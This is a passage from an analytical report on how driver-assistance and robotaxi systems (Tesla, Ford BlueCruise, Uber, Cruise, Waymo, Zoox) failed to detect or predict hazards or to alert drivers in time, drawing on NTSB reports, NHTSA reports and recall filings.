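In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to about $243 million. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) describes the verdict as the first to hold Tesla partly liable for misuse of Autopilot. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In June 2026,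 Tesla on Trial, an anonymous website that tracks lawsuits against the company, listed the judgment as appealed.

The verdict is good evidence of what jurors thought of Autopilot's safeguards, but not of what the car detected. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies the main claims of defective design as Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and its poor checks on driver attention. A jury could accept both claims whether the software had missed the Tahoe, detected it late or detected it in time.

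### San Antonio, 2024: alerts, but not about the car ahead

The two Ford crashes of early 2024 involved stationary cars rather than crossing trailers. In the first, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio. Visibility was fairly good for a night-time crash. The highway was straight and lit, and the NTSB puts the clear line of sight at 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it.

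The NTSB infers that the San Antonio car's system did not detect a hazard from two modules' records, which show that emergency braking was switched on but never requested. This isn't certain, because in the Philadelphia crash the same type of car detected a stationary vehicle and didn't request braking either. The San Antonio car may have detected the Honda, but with too little confidence to request braking. Another module could have shown whether it did, but it kept no data. Ford suggested that this was because the module had suddenly lost electrical power.

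Because that module was empty, there is also no record of whether a forward collision warning sounded. The driver told Ford that he didn't remember any alerts, but his memory is weak evidence because the car had sent Ford a record of two, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each combined a chime with a visual message to look back at the road.

The second alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in sight. If the driver had looked up at the chime and kept looking, he would very probably have had time to brake or change lanes. Instead, he kept glancing at the navigation screen. An alert about the driver can come early enough to prevent a crash that the car hasn't predicted. But the timing was a coincidence, since the chime would have sounded even if the lane had been empty.

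### Philadelphia, 2024: two seconds of recorded detections

In the second Ford crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Unlike in San Antonio, the module that records detections worked, and it saved a reading every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds before the crash.

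The table sets these readings beside the Elantra's approximate true distance, calculated from the Ford's speed. The confidence level runs from 0 to 5.

| Seconds before impact | True distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, as recorded by the Ford |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64 m | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right, confidence 0 |
| 1.8 | 57 m | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right, confidence 0 |
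| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 m to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | 13 m | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 m | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0 | 0 m | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0; collision warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, then, the software was still tracking the Genesis in the next lane. The record did not include the Elantra, which was closer and in the Ford's own lane. For the next six readings the module recorded no vehicle, which normally means the system has detected none within 150 metres.

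The module stores data only on the object that the system identifies as the vehicle ahead in its lane, although the system tracks other objects too. The road curved to the right and the Elantra stood left of the lane's centre, so the software might have detected it earlier without placing it in the Ford's path. In either case, the software had wrong information about the lane ahead for at least 1.4 of the two seconds that the module recorded.

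NTSB investigators could make out the Elantra, and what looks like a person beside it, in a stored camera image of only 120 by 160 pixels. The image was taken one second before impact, when the Elantra was about 100 feet (30 metres) away. Yet the camera software recorded no threat throughout, and its checks for problems such as a blocked lens returned normal values, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a silent failure in the published records.

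The system detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before the crash but did not identify its earlier perception as wrong. It requested a forward collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. The module doesn't record whether the car issued the warning, so the driver may or may not have heard a chime. The NTSB says that even if the warning sounded, it was too late for her to do anything.

#### How much earlier would have been early enough?

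A new federal standard will require a car travelling at 62 mph to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. The NTSB calculates that a car braking at 1 g would need to start at least 146 feet (44.5 metres) away. It also calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would still hit the vehicle if it started braking at that distance, but at about 39 mph. Doecke and colleagues (2020), whose crash study the NTSB cites, put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

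The Ford in Philadelphia was 44.5 metres from the Elantra about 1.4 seconds before impact, when the module was recording no vehicle. If the system had detected the Elantra one second earlier than it did and braked at once, the crash might therefore have been much less severe. However, the injury figures are for rear-end collisions between vehicles. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car, so earlier braking might not have saved them.

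A warning would have needed more time than automatic braking, and little time may have been available. At 71 mph, the curve and a crest in the road left at most about five seconds of clear view, and the Genesis may have blocked part of that. At the posted 45 mph, the clear view would have lasted nearly eight seconds. The NTSB concludes that at that speed the Ford's systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

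### Ford's two design choices

Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving when the car is traveling above 65 mph. This rule covers a vehicle that broke down ten minutes earlier, but not one that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors. Ford also allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Both crashes happened between 65 and 80 mph, where drivers can take their hands off the wheel even though the cruise control doesn't slow for the kind of obstacle that both cars hit.

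The second decision is to allow emergency braking only at the highest confidence level, 5 out of 5. The driver has no way of knowing the current level. The instrument panel shows whether BlueCruise is in hands-free or hands-on mode, but in Philadelphia BlueCruise was in hands-free mode while its confidence level for the car ahead was zero. A driver could understandably but wrongly take the hands-free symbol to mean that the system is perceiving the road reliably.

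According to the NTSB, Ford's manual doesn't mention that cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The manual says that collision warning and emergency braking can detect vehicles, including stationary ones, at any speed the car can reach, but warns that they may work less well at night. The NTSB calls this information "somewhat conflicting" and says it is unclear whether either system should have been expected to act in time.

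#### Ford's defence

Ford mainly argues that braking for false alarms is dangerous and that false alarms become more likely at high speed. It says its software balances this risk against the risk of missing something, and that it believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry. It attributes the low confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes to the limits of current sensors in general, not to its own system.

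Test results from the time partly support Ford. The 2022 Mach-E did well in the main American and European tests, but none of them tested emergency braking for a stopped car at more than about 50 mph. The NTSB says the systems' failure to respond effectively was "not unexpected" because both cars were going much faster. Ford also disclosed the driver's role in its manual, which tells drivers to watch the road at all times.

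These are good reasons not to brake hard on weak evidence, but they don't justify letting drivers go hands-free at speeds where the car won't slow for a stopped vehicle. Ford could have capped hands-free driving at 65 mph without improving its sensors or causing any extra false alarms. Drivers would have found the feature less useful, and some would have been going slower than the traffic around them, but they would have had cruise control that could respond to a stationary car.

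A cap might not have prevented either crash, though, because even below 65 mph, cruise control has to detect a stationary vehicle before it can slow down for it. In Philadelphia, the underlying problem was that the software detected the Elantra far too late. As far as the readings show, it detected no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, so the 65 mph rule probably made little difference. Lowering the confidence threshold from 5 to, say, 3 wouldn't have helped either, because the recorded confidence never rose above 0. In San Antonio, where the view was clear for longer, either design choice may have mattered more, but the missing data make it impossible to tell.

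### What case reports cannot show

Crash reports can't show how often driver-assistance systems fail to detect objects. If a car detects a stopped vehicle and brakes, or misses it but the driver notices and brakes, there is usually no crash to investigate. Investigators therefore mostly see crashes in which both the software and the driver failed. Five such crashes could involve a system that misses one stopped vehicle in a hundred or one that misses one in a million. Looking only at these crashes also makes drivers as a group seem less attentive than they are.

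Investigators don't hear about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff found a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month from the NTSB, which had found out because a police officer asked whether it had experience with BlueCruise. Since Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, it has probably never heard of many less serious ones.

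The evidence also depends heavily on the company whose product is under investigation. At Williston, no tool on the market could read the car's data, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret them. Tesla also provided the account of how the vision system tracked the truck at Delray Beach. In both 2024 crashes, Ford extracted and decrypted the data from its own modules. This doesn't mean that the companies misled anyone, and some of what they disclosed was unflattering. But the dispute over the Key Largo data shows why outsiders might want to check the companies' accounts independently, which they often can't do.

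Even complete logs contain only what engineers chose to record. Ford's module records the two seconds before a crash, which is too short to show when the Genesis changed lanes or whether the software had detected the Elantra earlier and lost track of it. It stores the car's request for a warning but not whether the warning sounded. If the software discarded a detection, the log may look the same as if the sensors had picked up nothing.

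Official findings of cause don't show how well the software perceived the road. For San Antonio, where the detection data are missing, the NTSB lists the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. For Philadelphia, where the data show a missed car, its probable cause focuses on the driver and the speed that Ford's system allowed, and doesn't mention detection. This focus is reasonable for an agency that wants to prevent the next crash, since a sober driver going 45 mph might have avoided this one. But Philadelphia provides better evidence of a perception error, although the stated causes alone would suggest San Antonio.

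### The answers for each crash

In the table, "not shown" means that the published records don't answer the question.

| Crash | Did the system err? | Did anything register the error? | Did the car send a signal? | Was it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Yes: it recorded no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds | No record that anything did | No collision warning; only hands-off alerts during the trip | No warning about the truck |
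| Delray Beach, 2019 | Yes: it didn't track the truck consistently, according to Tesla | Not shown | No | No warning about the truck |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Not settled by the verdict | Not settled by the verdict | Not settled by the verdict | Not settled by the verdict |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Yes: it missed the Honda or discarded the detection | Not shown: the module kept no data | Eyes-off alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact; collision warning not shown | The eyes-off alerts were, but they weren't about the Honda |
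| Philadelphia, 2024 | Yes: it recorded no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact | Not shown; it registered the Elantra itself at 0.4 seconds | It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds; whether one sounded is not shown | No |

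## Investigated failures of test vehicles and robotaxis

Nobody on board a robotaxi is responsible for catching its software's mistakes. Cruise (a subsidiary of General Motors), Waymo (owned by Google's parent company) and Zoox (owned by Amazon) have run Level 4 driverless cars on American streets, and all three have recalled software that misjudged other road users. The best-documented failure came earlier and involved a test car with a paid operator in the driver's seat.

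### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system did all the driving on mapped routes, but it was still in development, so Uber relied on the operator to catch its failures.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car travelled at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

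| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
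| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds |

In Tempe, the system detected something throughout but never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Its errors were in classification, tracking and prediction. At Williston and for much of the Philadelphia recording, by contrast, the cars registered no vehicle ahead.

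#### Why a new label erased the past

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

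The woman was in the middle of the left-turn lanes 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. A line through those two points leads into the car's lane, so keeping both positions would have helped the software predict her path. But the software started a new history each time it changed her label. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, because that was the goal it assigned to the label.

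A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's software was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

#### One second without braking

The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

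The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, it did this 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from the woman.

The delay probably did less harm than the errors before it. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at 0.71 g from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph if the full braking force had been applied immediately. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

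The alert came too late for the operator to avoid the crash. She had been streaming a video on her phone and had already looked up about a second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. An alert could therefore get her attention, but the system was not designed to issue one when its labels for the woman changed.

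#### No fault to report

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* describes the self-driving system as working normally when the car hit the pedestrian, with "no faults or diagnostic messages". The final report also found that the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber had made the operator responsible for monitoring diagnostic messages on a dashboard screen, but an operator who read every message would have learned nothing about the pedestrian. The preliminary report also said that Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator. The final report corrected this, documenting an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

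The software gave the late alert after calculating that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. Neither the alert nor any other record shows that it had identified its earlier labels or predictions as wrong.

#### Could the changing labels have served as an alarm?

A real object doesn't turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so at least some of the labels had to be wrong. The software could have detected the error without human-drawn labels or a second sensor. The labels had changed often enough to be suspicious well before the crash.

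The car was about 48 metres from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact, when its software changed her label to bicycle. Braking within Uber's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. A rule that slowed the car after several label changes could therefore have prevented the crash, or at least made it much less severe.

An alert to the operator would have been less reliable. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or until about two seconds before impact. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact would have given the operator less than two seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. An alert at 2.6 seconds would have given her about half a second.

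The main objection to such a rule is that labels may change often for harmless objects, such as a distant sign or a bush beside the road. The NTSB didn't report how often this happened in Uber's fleet, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from its reports. Ignoring objects outside the car's path would reduce false alarms, but in Tempe it would also have suppressed the valid alarm, because the system's predictions placed the woman outside the path until 1.5 seconds before impact. A better filter would consider every path she could have taken given her recorded positions.

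After the crash, Uber chose to correct the software's predictions instead of adding an alarm. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay. It then ran the crash data through the new software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The company responsible ran this simulation on a known crash, and the new software included other changes, but the result is still good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information for the car to brake earlier.

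The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking could have provided a second check, but Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. In these simulations, its system warned 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber kept these systems on when it resumed testing.

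### Wrong predictions about vehicles in plain view

Companies have to file a report with NHTSA when they recall driving software. These reports are brief and self-reported, but they usually describe which part of the software failed. In three of them, cars had detected another vehicle but predicted its movement wrongly.

#### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise explains the crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). As the bus pulled out of a stop, the software detected both of its sections. The rear section then hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

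Because the system linked the two sections, an error about the hidden front section also affected its estimate of the visible rear section. The rear section was slowing in front of the car, and the system should have given that section's measured position more weight than an estimate about the front.

Software can check for prediction errors of this kind more easily than for missed objects, because it can soon compare each prediction with what happened. Suppose the software predicts that a bus will keep its speed, but the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second, the bus is 0.25 metres behind its predicted position, which might look like measurement noise. After one second, it is 1 metre behind. A monitor could detect that, though at close range the car may already need to be braking. Cruise didn't say in its filing whether its software made any such comparison.

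Cruise had introduced the faulty software on 12 January, about ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its vehicles two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise said it knew of no other collision from the same cause.

#### Waymo and the backwards pickup

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the Waymo's lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both crashes to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

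Waymo (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. A persistent mismatch should be easier to detect than a momentary one, because the software can compare the pickup's direction with its movement at each new sensor reading. Waymo hasn't said how long either car had the pickup in view before hitting it.

A company can use one car's mistake to warn the rest of its fleet, even if no car detects the mistake in advance. A collision gives much clearer evidence of an error than a confidence score. In Phoenix, the second car hit the pickup minutes after the first, so any information from the first impact either didn't reach the second car or didn't change its behaviour. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished updating all 444 affected vehicles in January.

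#### Zoox and the car from a driveway

An empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The car was approaching from a driveway. According to Carrier Management (2025), the software predicted that the car would keep moving forward, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. But the car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard, but too late to avoid a collision.

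In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says that above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do. This is a calibration error in predicting behaviour. If the software had given substantial probability to both the other car moving on and the other car stopping, the robotaxi could have slowed enough to be safe either way. High confidence in one outcome removed the reason to slow, and it also would not have triggered a rule for requesting help only when confidence is low.

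#### When robotaxis fail to detect something

Zoox has also recalled software over detection failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes software that, at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, might not detect a person lying right beside the vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis whose software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes.

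NHTSA's form has a field for any warning that can occur before the defect causes trouble. Cruise and Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported"), and Zoox entered "Not Applicable" for the Las Vegas defect. These entries don't establish that the software registered nothing, but they give passengers and remote employees no information about what warning to expect.

### San Francisco, October 2023: a collision of the wrong kind

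On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to investigate. Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before that first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent also found that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident.

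The serious perception errors came next. As the woman fell, most of her body dropped out of the lidar's view, leaving her legs visible, and the software failed to locate her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software recorded the impact as a side collision, although she had been in front of the car.

That label determined what the car did next. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic. This car started to pull over, moving forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and dragging the woman underneath. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car had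 also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

The car had therefore detected that something was wrong and stopped. The danger arose because it misinterpreted what had happened. Pulling over is meant to reduce risk after a collision, but it depends on the same perception system that may have just failed. The software had been tracking a pedestrian, who disappeared from tracking close to the front of the car before the impact. A check for such disappearances might have kept the car still until somebody could look underneath it.

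Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. According to the NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a collision would be rare for one car but less rare across a large fleet, and the wide range suggests that Cruise was very unsure of its estimate.

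Outsiders can check only part of this account because the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024). According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Austin, January 2026: a question and a wrong answer

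At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service.

The NTSB published a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March. According to the report, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

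Unlike the other cars, this one detected its uncertainty about the right object and identified the one fact it needed. It signalled in time and waited for a reply. The failure came afterwards, when the agent gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it.

#### How remote assistance works and fails

Remote assistants usually don't steer or brake. In the Austin case, the car sent a specific question to an assistant and resumed driving once it received an answer. This lets an assistant help from hundreds of miles away without a connection fast enough to drive the car remotely, but the assistant's answer can also override a correct decision to stop.

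The car didn't have to treat the answer as final. Suppose its software estimated a 70 percent chance that the bus had active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would be

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5 percent.

That is still about 1 in 22, which seems high when children may be crossing. The software could ask a second agent, or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detected flashing red lights. Either would delay the car slightly. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't say how Waymo's software weighs an answer, what images the agent had or why the agent answered "No".

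A yes-or-no question may also make mistakes more likely. An agent might honestly answer "No" after looking while the lights were dark, or at an image that cut off a stop arm. Asking the agent to describe the bus's lights and stop arms separately might reveal the mistake, though it would take longer.

Signal delay between cars and remote staff is another weakness. US Senator Edward Markey found in an investigation that the delay varied widely between companies and that each company set its own limit for an unsafe delay. All the companies he asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how often remote staff give wrong answers. Waymo was the only company using remote staff overseas, many of whom had no US driving licence, but this doesn't explain the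 Austin error because the agent was in Michigan.

Remote assistance suits a car that has already stopped or has plenty of time before it must act, but even a perfect remote agent can't help in a sudden emergency. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran between two stopped cars into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

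#### Repeated incidents and a disputed fix

The January incident was one of many. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo said a software problem had contributed to cases in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then continued. It updated the software on 17 November, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

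On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. The incident with the remote agent came a month later, and two days after that the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By spring 2026, the district had counted at least 19 incidents. The broadcaster 11Alive also found at least six cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses in Atlanta.

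In December, Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. It refused the district's request to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, also said that Waymo cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure doesn't measure whether the cars obey school-bus signals.

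Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed attempts to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, and asks what evidence would make a company suspend service. He estimates that Waymo's record on this may be about ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he calls the calculation rough and doesn't show the working, so it deserves little weight. He argues more convincingly that repeated failed fixes should reduce trust in the next one. A reader replied that people commit traffic violations constantly, and that a fleet with fewer deaths overall might be worth some rare failures.

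Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus on East Oltorf Street, one of them following the Waymo. The agent's answer was still wrong, but comparing Waymo with human drivers requires a count of all the buses that each encountered. So many of the reports probably come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It said in its preliminary report that it intends to issue safety recommendations, and Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

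### When doubt led to a stop, a question or nothing

The table compares what each car registered with what it did. "Not shown" means that the public accounts don't answer the question.

| Case | Kind of error | What the software registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Classification, tracking and prediction | Changing labels, then an imminent collision | Nothing about the labels; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
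| Cruise and the bus, 2023 | Prediction | Any doubt: not shown | Braked too late |
| Waymo and the pickup, 2023 | Prediction | Any doubt: not shown | Hit the pickup; a second car did the same |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Lost pedestrian and misclassified impact | A side collision | Stopped, then pulled over |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | Prediction | High confidence in the wrong outcome | Slowed and steered, then braked hard too late |
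| Waymo, Austin, 2026 | Remote agent's wrong answer | Doubt about the bus's signals | Stopped, asked and drove on |

The Waymo car in Austin could signal its uncertainty as a question because Waymo had given its software a category for school buses and a prompt about their signals. In Tempe, the uncertainty appeared only as a series of conflicting labels, and Uber had not programmed its system to respond to that pattern. The Zoox robotaxi's system registered too little uncertainty in the first place.

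An automated driving system can also detect a hazard and still not respond strongly enough. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Like the driver-assistance crashes, these cases can't show how often the systems work properly. Waymo cars may well stop, request help and get the right answer many times a day, but the companies don't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

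Stopping whenever the system is uncertain would cause other problems. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a power cut in San Francisco. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. A car stopped for a loading school bus can usually wait where it is, but one stopped in an intersection may need to move before anyone has resolved the uncertainty.

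## Defect investigations and crash records across whole fleets

NHTSA can order a manufacturer to hand over records of similar crashes across its whole fleet, so it can look beyond a single crash. Its investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation. If that supports the concern, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, with more technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers. It typically finishes this second stage within 18 months, then closes the case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

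In one of these investigations, NHTSA is trying to establish whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects when its cameras have a poor view of the road and whether it warns the driver in time. Despite its name, FSD is Level 2 driver assistance.

### How Tesla's software is meant to notice poor visibility

Tesla's FSD perceives the road through cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognize when the view is too poor and alert the driver. NHTSA counts a condition as degraded visibility only if the car cannot overcome it on its own. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because the car has wipers and headlights.

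The system assesses only the quality of the view. This should be easier than detecting a missed object, because glare and fog tend to affect much of the image and often last for many seconds. If production software does this poorly, there is little reason to expect it to detect that it has missed a single vehicle.

### Nine crashes with late alerts or none

NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation (PE24031) in October 2024, after four crashes. It first asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), about FSD's general ability to detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and narrowed it to whether the software detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver early enough.

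In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these there were, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

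The further crashes therefore involved both a perception error and a failed check on perception. NHTSA found that the system did not detect a degraded state "and/or" did not alert the driver in time, so the finding does not establish which part of the check failed. That distinction determines whether the software needs better detection of glare or a different rule for alerting the driver.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, and the answers to some of them would separate the two. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for four time intervals for each visibility condition that makes FSD hand control back to the driver.

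| Interval | What a long interval would indicate |
|---|---|
| From the obstruction coming into view to the software recognizing it | The software is slow to register the problem |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The software registers the problem but is slow to respond |
| From first detection to an alert | The driver stays uninformed about a problem the software has registered |
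| From the alert to disengagement | The driver has more time to prepare |

NHTSA also wants a count of the visibility alerts on each drive that ended in a crash, sorted into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". A non-driver-facing alert would be direct evidence that the software had detected poor visibility without alerting the driver. NHTSA hasn't published these counts for the nine crashes.

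#### A quieter alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and what tests it ran to see how the change affected safety. One possible reason is that the alert often came on when FSD was working well. A less intrusive alert would then annoy drivers less and might keep them from ignoring it. But drivers can easily miss a silent yellow message while watching the road, as Level 2 drivers are supposed to do.

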